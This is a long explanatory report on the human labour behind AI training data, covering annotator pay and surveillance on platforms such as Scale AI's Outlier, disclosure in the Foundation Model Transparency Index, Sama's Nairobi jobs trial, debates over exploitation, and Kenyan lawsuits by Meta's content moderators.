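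Two of the researchers held two 90-minute online workshops in 2021 with eight people who work in AI, most of them researchers. Some participants distinguished expert annotators, such as doctors and lawyers, from everyone else, and described the experts as well paid and sought after. An AI researcher called Antony said of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earn perhaps 20 or 25 cents a task, that "people don't really care" about quality. He blamed piece rates and added that the engineers didn't want to check the work either.

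Amie instead attributed poor work to the instructions, which engineers changed about every two weeks as they tested their models. Annotators who had just mastered one method had to drop it for another. When she showed engineers an image that was hard to label, they laughed.

Eight volunteers at a workshop cannot represent a profession, and Bennett and colleagues present their findings only as illustrations. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) describes interviews by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan in which AI developers spoke more harshly, calling the people who supplied their data "corrupt", "lazy" and "non-compliant". Those people included health workers, farmers and wildlife patrollers, who knew far more about the subject than the developers did.

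These attitudes may help to explain why so many technical papers leave out information about annotators. A researcher who thinks anyone could have done the labelling has little reason to describe who did. Harvey and colleagues note that many papers do not describe the annotation at all, and that machine learning researchers have long undervalued data work, though they do not present the undervaluing as the reason for the omission.

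### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest check on what developers disclose about their models, in the documents they publish with them and elsewhere. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. Researchers at Stanford and other universities began the index with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). They give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public.

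Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of all three editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Data labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Every company was opaque on the subject |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Several companies disclosed that they used no human labour to create training data |
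| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | One point for describing pay, location and protections, and one for the instructions given to workers |

In 2024, data labour was one of the three areas in which companies released the most new information. The improvement was not quite what critics of the industry had hoped for, because much of the new information was that companies had no data workers. That is a proper disclosure and it earned points, but the public learned nothing new from it about conditions at the companies that did use data workers.

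The scores of 58 and 40 are not strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions in 2025 and scored a different set of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some of the fall is real, since in several cases a company had withdrawn information it used to publish. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

Labour also counts for very little in the total score. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had a separate category for it, but the 2025 edition merged it into a group of 12 questions on how companies acquire data. Three of these concern new data made by people, covering its main sources, the instructions given to workers, and how the workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. A company could refuse to answer all three and still score 97 out of 100. The average score therefore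 can't show whether disclosure about workers improved, although the 2025 researchers found companies least open about the resources that go into a model, which include labour.

### Reasons for saying little

A company might defend its silence as trade secrecy, since labelling instructions describe in detail how a product should behave and a competitor could copy them. Such secrecy is common in the business. Alamo had signed a confidentiality agreement with its main client, and Miceli and Posada had to sign one before Alamo let them in. When that client wanted pictures of identity cards to train a program to spot forgeries, Alamo's managers had to persuade staff to photograph their own cards and their relatives' without revealing much about what the pictures were for.

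The argument that disclosure would help rivals is strongest for instructions and weakest for wages. A rival learns very little about a model from knowing what its raters in Manila earn an hour. OpenAI named its vendors and printed long excerpts of its instructions in 2022, and it still had the most successful chatbot in the world by the end of that year.

Workers' privacy is another possible reason, and a legitimate concern when teams are small. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors anonymously and published the replies as percentages. Only 19 answered, and seven nationalities had one respondent each, so a colleague could probably have recognised the single Zimbabwean or Uruguayan. A company could avoid identifying workers by publishing a range of pay for each region.

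The survey is the best evidence that technical papers can describe raters, and Ouyang and colleagues deserve credit for it. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and most had a university degree. Seventeen of the 19 agreed or strongly agreed that the pay was fair, and nobody disagreed. All of them were glad they had done the work. This is very different from what the labellers in Nairobi said. But fewer than half of the contractors replied, and the survey came from the company they were working for. The appendix that reports the survey does not give the pay rate.

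### Jobs that state governments worry about

The omission of data workers from technical papers matters more because official reports on AI leave them out too. Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of official AI committees in all 18 American states that had published one. They found that the reports overlooked the low-wage workers in poorer countries who label and curate training data, which made AI look clean and automated.

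They make this point in their discussion and did not count mentions of data workers, but they did count the risks that the committees discussed. Eight of the 18 reports mentioned growing inequality or worse jobs, about the same share as in the academic literature. Only three mentioned the concentration of power and unfair sharing of AI's benefits, a risk that appears in 41 percent of the academic sources. The committees were concerned about workers whom AI might replace but said little about the people already working to produce it.

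Part of this has an innocent explanation, because a state committee answers to the state's residents, who don't include a labeller in Nairobi. But some raters live in the United States, as some of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors did.

The committees also heard mostly from people unlikely to raise the subject. New Jersey's committee promised in its report to prioritise underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside advisers came from industry and three from civic groups. Most committees treated AI's arrival as inevitable, and New Jersey's warned that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". The committees therefore mostly discussed how to use AI safely, and rarely whether to slow or refuse it.

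## Scale AI and the platforms that class annotators as independent contractors

OpenAI used Scale AI to find some of the people who rated InstructGPT's answers. Scale, a San Francisco company, has recruited annotators since 2016 through websites such as Remotasks and Outlier. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), published by the Vienna privacy organisation noyb, puts the number of workers on Outlier alone at more than 900,000. Scale calls them "contributors" and classes them as independent contractors.

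An independent contractor is ordinarily someone like a plumber, who sets his own price, brings his own tools, and can send someone else if he is ill. The law gives him no minimum wage or overtime because it assumes he is running a business. On an annotation platform, the company sets the price and the time allowed, may take screenshots of the worker's screen, and checks her face to make sure nobody else is doing the work.

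### From sign-up to payment

Platforms advertise on their own websites and on LinkedIn. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, the Brazilian journalist Dias (2026) mentions recruitment that ran to more than 42,000 job posts. Applicants must first prove their identity, which on Outlier they do through Persona, a verification firm. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Outlier's privacy policy allows Scale to collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker last uses the site.

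Annotators train for particular projects, usually without pay. Workers in five countries told the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch that Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language specialist in Portugal says she earns roughly the minimum wage, and "for sure" less than that when she counts the unpaid hours. Another worker in Portugal estimated the true rate at about $4 an hour. These are individual workers' estimates, so they show that such rates occur but not how often.

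Once an annotator qualifies, tasks appear in a queue, which is empty when the client has sent no work. Many tasks have a time limit. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, alleged in a lawsuit that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then cut or refused payment when work ran over the limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

If a project pays $30 an hour and the platform allows 20 minutes for a task, the task pays $10. A careful worker who needs half an hour earns $20 an hour. If the task is a physics problem that takes her an hour because it is much harder than the platform estimated, the platform's mistake cuts her pay to $10 an hour.

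On some Outlier projects, software captures the worker's screen about once a minute. The screenshots can include other browser tabs and private notifications. According to Popular AI's summary of Scale's August 2026 notice, the company normally deletes them after seven days. If the software detects a breach of the rules, Scale can suspend the worker or withhold her pay, in severe cases based on a single screenshot. She can refuse the monitoring, but then she can't do paid work on that project.

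A suspended worker needs someone to appeal to. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores platforms on their labour standards, found that only eight of the 16 platforms it scored had an adequate process for decisions affecting workers. Appen, one of the biggest annotation platforms, was not one of them.

Remotasks closed accounts on a larger scale in Kenya, where workers told the news agency AFP that the site suddenly shut them out in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Remotasks's parent company replied that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, that it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules, and that it had paid for every completed task. The first two explanations are an odd combination, because a company leaving a country closes accounts even if their owners broke no rules. The dispute over pay may depend on what counts as "completed", since a platform can decline to count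 a task as completed.

### Projects without a client

Workers often don't know whose model they are helping to build. Platforms list projects under nicknames or brief descriptions, and workers commonly sign a confidentiality agreement when they accept a project. On the platform Telus, Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. The listing did not name a client. In 2024 another project offered workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico between $2 and $20 for ten videos of a child doing things such as blowing out candles or kicking a ball. Appen did not answer her questions about the clients or purpose of such projects.

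Secrecy about clients can hide work that annotators would have refused to do. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that Appen supplied a secret US military unit called Big Safari, so annotators in Africa had helped the US military without knowing it. Secrecy also weakens complaints about pay, because a story about low pay on a little-known website attracts less attention than one that names Google or Amazon.

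Trade secrecy may justify keeping an unreleased product secret from hundreds of thousands of workers, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the client's name from a worker who is about to film her child for that client.

Outsiders learned about these projects mainly from workers who talked despite the risk. Dias contacted workers directly and joined the groups where they help each other with instructions. Appen's terms bar workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups or chats, so anyone who explained a task to her there risked losing the work.

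Outlier's recruitment advertising also leaves out some of the work. Outlier invites people with strong credentials to "become the expert that AI learns from", but Down (2026) reported in the Guardian investigation *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that Scale had paid tens of thousands of people for work that included combing through Instagram accounts, collecting copyrighted material and transcribing the soundtracks of pornography. Some of Outlier's work is surely as expert as the advertisement promises, but applicants would also want to know about these other tasks.

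### Who pays for the waiting

When SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, asked Scale about its workers, the company replied that platforms provide "flexible, on-demand earning opportunities" to people who choose when and how much they work. Workers can log in whenever they like, but they can't choose whether any tasks will be available.

The Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a Communications Workers of America report. Two thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid when there were no tasks. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year.

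As a rough calculation from those medians, 29 paid hours at $15 come to $435. A worker who also waits three unpaid hours earns that sum in 32 hours, or $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours, the rate falls to $11.76. Unpaid waiting thus lowers hourly pay to between 9 and 22 percent below the advertised wage, a difference that a survey of hourly pay alone would miss.

Other results suggest that data quality also suffers. 87 percent of the workers surveyed said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among workers given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

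The sample is small, and it isn't random because nobody has a list of American data workers to draw from. A union that campaigns on their conditions may also hear more from dissatisfied workers. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of being an independent contractor, because it covers people who work for the technology companies' many subcontractors, including raters of Google's search results. Of those surveyed, 23 percent had health insurance through an employer. The survey does show that low pay and unpaid waiting are not confined to poor countries.

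Fairwork's broader survey covered more than 750 workers in 100 countries. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing* reports that 31 percent had at some point gone unpaid and 38 percent had been paid late. One Nigerian worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk received gift cards but wanted the money paid into a bank account. The survey averaged fewer than eight people per country, too few to compare countries. It also covered online gig workers in general, including translators and designers, so the 31 percent is not a rate for annotators.

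In Brazil, Dias found people checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, some of them about politics or catastrophic floods. They were expected to judge 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and earned $3.50 for each hour completed successfully. That was more than the Brazilian average for such work, which she puts at under $2 an hour, but in many cases the money never came. Under pressure and without proper guidelines, workers began asking ChatGPT for the answers. The pay and the time limit gave them a strong incentive to do this, and Meta sometimes received a chatbot's judgement when it was paying for a person's.

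### Venezuela

Venezuelans became some of the industry's most important data workers during their country's economic collapse and the Covid-19 pandemic. Julián Posada tells their story in his book *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026). He and Milagros Miceli had earlier studied the instructions that clients give annotators.

In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada recalled how he came to the subject. Around 2019, his colleague Florian Schmidt was studying web traffic to annotation sites. The traffic from India and the Philippines was no surprise, since both have large outsourcing industries, but Schmidt couldn't explain why a great deal also came from Venezuela. Posada spoke Spanish and was looking for a doctoral topic. The pandemic kept him from travelling, so he did the research remotely.

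He argues that the platforms profit from economic crisis. Prices in Venezuela rose so fast that a local salary could lose most of its value within months, so a small income in a foreign currency became worth having, even for well-qualified people. A platform needs no office or factory to reach them, so it can take on workers wherever an economy has just collapsed. It also owes them no redundancy payments if it later finds cheaper workers.

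Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the word means. If it means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, a worker can be exploited and still be better off than without the job. The income Venezuelans gained, which defenders of the platforms rightly point out, therefore doesn't answer Posada's criticism. A better test is whether platforms pay people less for the same work because those people have fewer alternatives.

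One project that Dias found asked people for ten photographs and ten five-second videos of identity documents. Americans received $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. The task was the same everywhere, so effort can't explain the difference. The pattern is consistent with the platform paying people in each country as little as they would accept, though living costs also differ, and a client might value an American passport more than a Mexican one if it had too few American examples.

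Posada's research covers one country in an extreme crisis, and workers in Portugal or Texas have more alternatives, but his reason for starting it applies more widely. Around 2018, universities, companies and international organisations were publishing principles for ethical AI, and he was upset to find that the principles rarely mentioned labour. When they did, they discussed the future of work. The official committees in American states later made the same omission.

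### Who sets the price

Platforms also have to satisfy their customers, some of which are much larger than they are. A report by SOMO in March 2026 mapped the suppliers of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI, and the five technology companies together use at least 30 of them. Amazon has the most, with 18.

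SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) attributes these conditions to the imbalance of power between technology companies and the platforms that supply them. A platform may depend on one client, and in one case a technology company accounted for 48 percent of a supplier's profits. The client uses several suppliers, so it can move work to the cheapest or demand tighter deadlines. Google stopped using Appen after American workers asked for a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. This doesn't prove that the request was the reason, but other workers are likely to have concluded that it was.

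SOMO's study is good evidence of who buys from whom, which the companies seldom disclose. It is weaker evidence about wages, because a powerful client can force down a supplier's prices without the supplier cutting its workers' pay by as much. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which noyb names among Scale's customers.

Scale could have afforded to pay Outlier's workers for training. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49 percent of the company, which valued it at over $29 billion.

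### The California lawsuits

In December 2024 McKinney brought a class action in San Francisco. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran long and moved them to worse-paid projects without notice. He argued that this much control made Scale an employer.

California law favoured him unusually strongly. Its "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions: that she works free of its control, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second looks almost impossible for Scale to prove, because it sells labelled data and the workers label it.

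King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* reports that Scale denied the claims but agreed to settle for that amount, so the judge did not have to rule on them. The court has given the deal preliminary approval. King & Siegel represents workers in such cases and wrote the account partly to attract more of them, so its view that the law threatens the whole industry deserves some caution. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If 10,000 of them shared the fund equally, each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees. The settlement is less than a tenth of one percent of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale.

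The settlement money is a gain for workers who would otherwise have received nothing, and it followed public exposure and a lawsuit. But the settlement sets no precedent, gives nothing to workers outside California, and leaves open whether Outlier's workers are employees. *Crowded Out of Protection* (2025), by the ILAW Network, an international network of labour lawyers, identifies the underlying difficulty, that law regulates this work locally while the platforms operate across borders.

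Amber Rogowicz later also sued Scale over misclassification and underpayment. According to Best of AI's *Scale AI hit by its second wage theft lawsuit*, Scale replied that it had paid her fairly and had dismissed her for breaking its community guidelines, and it suggested that her lawyers were copying earlier suits. In January 2025 six contractors claimed that disturbing material on Outlier had caused them severe psychological harm, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*.

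A later suit complicates the argument about classification. According to Gazetteer SF, a former full-time employee of Scale alleged that she too went without meal breaks and that managers discouraged her from recording overtime. If she is right, employee status alone would not have solved Outlier's problems, though it gave her clearer grounds to sue. The US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale, which counts in the company's favour, but federal law uses a looser test for contractor status than California's.

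### Five complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It filed them on behalf of five Outlier workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It worked with a French legal association, the research group DiPLab and the technical investigators Reversing.Works. Scale has no main office in the Union, so noyb filed each complaint with the data protection authority in the worker's own country (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

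noyb makes three allegations. It accuses Scale of letting trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook run on workers' devices while they worked, of putting them through repeated face checks, and of ignoring requests for copies of their data. The trackers allegedly sent out workers' internet addresses, identifiers and details of the pages they were using. Researchers counted as many as 19, and said that some of the records would allow someone to replay a work session. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb.

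Meta, which owns Facebook, is a customer of Scale and owns nearly half of it. An Outlier worker may therefore be working for Meta without knowing it, while Meta receives data about her work. The complaints do not establish that anyone at Meta used the data to learn about the workers, and advertisers put the same trackers on ordinary shopping sites.

Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It said it checks and monitors workers to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also said that workers switch on the screen recorder themselves, and that it neither sells their data nor uses it to train customers' models.

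The fraud is real, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including Outlier accounts. Face checks are an obvious remedy, although they would also stop a woman from letting her sister finish a batch of tasks. But fraud does not explain the trackers, because a TikTok advertising tracker can't be used to check who is at the keyboard. Outlier's privacy policy lists marketing as a purpose for sharing data with social networks.

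The argument about consent is also weaker than it sounds. Popular AI points out that Scale's notice on screen monitoring relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This separate ground in the GDPR requires a company to weigh its needs against the worker's rights. It may be legally sounder, because consent must be freely given and a worker who refuses loses the paid session. But the notice covers only the screen recorder, so it doesn't show whether the trackers were lawful. No regulator has ruled on any of the complaints.

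### Why people take the work

The American survey report that documents low pay and unpaid waiting also has a section headed "Workers value flexible and accessible work". Someone who looks after a parent, or who is too ill to work some mornings, may prefer low-paid work at home to better-paid work across town. In much of the world, the other work available is often worse.

Employment law allows an employer to let people log in when they please and still pay them for training, for the full time a task takes, and for hours spent waiting at its request. The difficulty is the number of workers. Outlier can admit 900,000 people because it costs almost nothing to keep most of them waiting. If it had to pay for the waiting, it would probably take on far fewer people and give them steadier work.

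Some workers would lose by that, probably including those who value flexibility most. Others, who now get a few uncertain hours a week, would earn a living from the work. Lawmakers and workers could reasonably disagree about which group matters more, but the phrase "choose when and how much they work" makes it sound as though each worker has already made that choice for herself.

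## Sama and the case for data work as a route out of poverty

Sama, the San Francisco firm that employed OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi, openly advertised the people who did its work. Part of what it sold clients was the assurance that their money gave poor young people in East Africa a proper job. The usual criticism that accounts of AI leave out the labour therefore does not apply to Sama. A better criticism is that Sama presented the jobs as a kind of gift, which makes it hard for workers to bargain over their terms.

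### Work in place of aid

Leila Janah founded the firm in 2008 as a charity named Samasource. She called the small digital tasks it passed on to people in poor countries *microwork*, and promoted them as a way to end poverty. Companies already paid for work such as tagging photographs and tidying up lists, so they could help poor people by paying them to do it, without donating anything. The industry calls this impact sourcing, which means deliberately outsourcing work to poor or disadvantaged people and presenting it as a form of development. According to S4YE, a youth employment coalition at the World Bank, Samasource also helped other companies plan and measure their own impact sourcing.

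In 2019 Samasource became a for-profit company with the old charity as a shareholder. Janah died early the next year. In 2026 Sama was still saying that its staff received living wages and full benefits.

In Sama's *Ethical AI*, a friend of Janah's at the firm recalls that a randomised trial had been Janah's dream. By 2016, the friend writes, the firm "had long known" that it was doing good and wanted someone to validate this. That is a poor attitude with which to start an experiment, but the economists who ran it published unfavourable results for one of Sama's two programmes as well as favourable results for the other.

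### What the economists found

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 applicants to Sama's free digital skills course, which ran five hours a day for ten days. Sama recruited applicants through groups working in Nairobi's poor settlements. They had to be between 18 and 35 and have a high school certificate and good English. Their average age was 24, half were women, and about 60 percent had no job.

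The three economists, all at MIT, divided the applicants at random into three groups. They turned away 281 people, who could not apply again for a year or two. Another 286 took the course but could not apply for a job at Sama afterwards. The other 548 took the course and had their names sent to Sama's recruiters, but still had to pass the interviews. This group is so large because Sama won a big contract and for three months wanted every trainee as a possible recruit. Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups probably came from the course or the job. Interviewers telephoned people about 16 months after they joined the study and again at about two and a half years.

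These were the results of the last survey, with each trained group's figure calculated from its estimated difference from the people turned away.

| | People | Monthly earnings, Kenyan shillings | Without a job | Hours worked a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned away | 281 | 13,440 | 30% | 27 |
| Course only | 286 | 15,470 | 29% | 28 |
| Course and job referral | 548 | 18,410 | 20% | 33 |

People with a referral earned 37 percent more than those the economists had turned away, a difference of about 5,000 shillings a month, or a little under $50. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 59 percent. Only half of the people with a referral ever worked at Sama. If the whole gain came through those jobs, the people who got one earned on average about 10,000 shillings a month more than they otherwise would have.

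Women gained 60 percent, compared with 26 percent for men. People with a referral also had about 7,700 shillings more in savings and rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. When Kenya introduced its first Covid restrictions in March 2020, incomes fell sharply among the people turned away but held up in the referral group, because Sama's staff could work from home.

These large effects are hard to reconcile with the claim that Sama's ordinary jobs left people worse off. But the referral group worked about 22 percent more hours, so its earnings per hour were only about 12 percent higher. Most of the gain came from having a job or working more hours, and little from higher hourly pay.

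Atkin and colleagues call Sama's pay "generous" at $301 a month including benefits, or about two and a half times the minimum wage. Over 22 nine-hour shifts, that comes to $1.52 an hour, the same as the minimum wage for receptionists that TIME used for comparison. Whether the pay looks generous or merely legal therefore depends on which of Kenya's minimum wages it is compared with.

The results of the 16-month survey are also uncertain because about 61 percent of the referral group answered it, compared with 91 percent of the people turned away. The economists attributed the lower response to busy work schedules and reached far more people the second time by calling outside working hours.

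The trial's most serious limit is the kind of work it studied. The economists describe jobs such as tagging images and classifying data for clients like Google and Walmart. Sama also began moderating Facebook posts during the years of the trial, but the economists did not compare moderators, who saw material such as beheadings, with workers who tagged photographs of shop shelves. The trial therefore provides good evidence about tagging and classification jobs but almost none about content moderation.

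### Training without a job

The course alone did little. After 16 months its graduates were doing slightly worse than the people turned away. After two and a half years they were doing slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Atkin and colleagues think the course raised graduates' hopes of a technical job without supplying one, so they held out for one. The men eventually took other work and recovered, but on average the women did not.

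Sama told these graduates that they could apply for its jobs after about a year, then kept them ineligible because the experiment continued, which may have added to the waiting. The economists checked whether this explained the dip. If it had, people interviewed later should have given up on Sama and found other work, but they were doing even worse.

Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, criticised the phrase "human capital", which development officials like, in an interview published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, before India's AI summit in 2026. She said that people who use the phrase talk about reskilling and upskilling but have engineers in mind. By her account, if they mention data labelling at all, they describe it as an entry-level job, a step towards something else, or "the future of work", although people have been doing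 it for ten years.

She also said that young Kenyans have degrees, speak English and know their way around a computer, "but there's no jobs". The trial mostly supports her. If a lack of skills had kept these young people poor, a course in the skills Sama needed should have raised their earnings, but it took a job to do that. Ferguson found that development agencies in Lesotho made a similar substitution, describing a political problem as a technical one. Describing poverty as a lack of "human capital" places the problem in the worker, where training can fix it, and draws attention away from what employers pay and whom they hire.

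One of the trial's findings supports the view that Kinyua dislikes. Entry-level staff stayed at Sama for 25 months on average. People in the trial who had left the firm were still earning about 8,200 shillings a month more than those turned away, while people still there were earning about 9,700 more. The job does seem to have helped those who left earn more afterwards. But hiring and leaving were not random, and Sama's best recruits may simply have been good at finding work.

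### Whether a deal that helps both sides can be unfair

Philosophers had been debating this for years in the case of sweatshops, the factories in poor countries that make cheap clothes for rich ones. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), Matt Zwolinski argued that a worker who takes such a job shows that she prefers it to her other options. On his view, outsiders who get the factory closed take away her best option without replacing it.

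Alan Wertheimer worked out the logic behind this argument in *Exploitation* (1996). Defenders of sweatshops often borrow from him, although he thought a deal can be exploitative even when both sides want it. A company has no duty to hire anyone in Nairobi, and if it hires people there on poor terms, they are still better off than if it had stayed in San Francisco. The puzzle is how helping someone a little could be worse than not helping her. Philosophers call the principle that it cannot be worse the nonworseness claim.

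Wertheimer considered a price fair if it was roughly what informed buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market. A low wage can pass this test where many capable people compete for few jobs, as in Nairobi, because the market wage is low. By this test, an employer who pays that wage has not taken special advantage of anyone.

The usual reply is that being better off than with no deal doesn't show that a deal is fair. In 1903 an English court heard about a tug whose master had told a ship in danger, "£1,000 or no rope." The ship's master agreed and kept his ship, so both sides gained, but the court still thought the price unfair and allowed the tug only £200. His agreement showed that the rope was worth £1,000 to him, but not that the price was fair, because he would have agreed to almost anything. A graduate with rent due and no other job offer is in a similar but less desperate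 position.

Jeremy Snyder's *Needs Exploitation* (2008) adds a reason why hiring on bad terms can be worse than not hiring. In his view, an employer whose staff depend on it for their basic needs owes them more than it owes strangers, and should give up as much of its gain as it reasonably can until they have a decent living. So a company can stay out of Nairobi without wronging anybody, but it takes on obligations to the people it hires there.

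All of them use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. In the Marxist sense, an employer exploits workers by keeping the value they produce beyond what it pays them. By that definition, any company that profits from its staff exploits them, so even OpenAI's well-paid engineers are exploited. The Marxist definition draws attention to where the money goes, but it does not help much in telling a good data job from a bad one.

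Much of the disagreement over Sama arises because the two sides are answering different questions. Zwolinski's is whether the jobs beat the alternatives, and the trial showed that they did, at least for ordinary annotation. Snyder's depends on how much Sama and its clients gained and what they could have afforded to pay, which the economists did not measure. The best evidence on that comes from the OpenAI contract, under which the labellers took home a small fraction of the hourly fee.

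Defenders warn that higher pay destroys jobs. This argument is weak for the OpenAI contract, because better pay would have cost the company little. It is stronger where a client can easily send the same work to a cheaper supplier.

Both sides of the argument accept that consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. Former moderators say that Sama recruited them for what they took to be call-centre jobs, and that they learned what the work was only after signing, in some cases after moving to Kenya from another country. If that is true, the defence fails by its own standard, because a choice made on false information is weak evidence of what the person prefers. Sama has denied wrongdoing and says that it hires openly. The hourly fee is a smaller example. It became public only after the labelling had ended, so a labeller who wanted to ask for a larger share had no published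 figure to cite.

### The moderators' cases

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and about 1,500 people worked on the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating some of the worst material on Meta's sites, including child abuse. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator there, tried to organise a strike in 2019 and lost his job.

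He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. His allegations included human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting (Nothias 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). A month later, lawyers for the two companies asked the court to stop him talking to the press, and about 80 organisations publicly supported him.

Meta's main defence was that it was not in Kenya, since its registered companies are in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri kept it in the case, persuaded partly by the argument that it offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising money from them. Nothias writes that a company without formal registration can be "both fully present and strategically absent". Not being registered in a country helps a company avoid blame far more than cloud metaphors do, because it affects who has to appear in court.

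When Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023, it blamed "the current economic climate". Some of the workers it laid off also lost the right to stay in Kenya. In March, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

That June, Justice Byram Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with psychiatric care. He also held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they did their work in Facebook's own software. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) shows how much the moderators' British supporters hoped the ruling would achieve. But the order was only interim, and the official text in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) carries a notice that another court has reviewed the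 decision.

Mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, failed that autumn. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies kept asking for more time and then refused to accept any responsibility. In December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases.

ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the moderators' claim at $1.6 billion, which would be more than $8 million per moderator. Nothias gives the same figure for the compensation fund that victims of hate speech in Ethiopia want from Meta in another Kenyan case, so one of the two sources may have confused the claims.

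In that Ethiopian case, the High Court held that it could hear the petition because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. A contractor employed the moderators, but their presence in the city still gave the court jurisdiction over Meta.

Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in the moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to allAfrica. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination about her sworn statement. The moderators say she wrongly claimed in it that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's amended petition. Nearly four years after Motaung first sued, the court had decided much about who could be a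 defendant but had not ruled on whether his allegations were true.

Others have sued since the early cases. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a suit for an average of 120 million shillings per moderator.

### Footage from the glasses

After 2023, Sama continued to label data for Meta. In early 2026, workers told journalists they had seen video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses showing people using the bathroom or having sex.

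Here the silence about data work affected customers too. Someone who asks his glasses what he is looking at may know that software will process the picture, but not imagine a person in Nairobi watching it. Meta replied that people review such material to improve the product, and that it gets users' clear consent. The wearer's consent does not cover other people the glasses record, such as a woman who walks past him in a towel.

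Meta then ended its work with Sama, saying that the firm did not meet its standards. On 16 April 2026 Sama gave notice to 1,108 employees, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the contract and failed. Annepeace Alwala, who ran its Kenyan operation, explained that "client programs evolve", but Meta had cancelled this one within weeks of the workers' accounts reaching the press.

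The timing does not prove that the press reports caused the cancellation, and Meta may have had real complaints about how Sama handled private video. But if the problem was that strangers were watching people undress, Meta was more responsible for it than Sama, which only reviewed what Meta sent.

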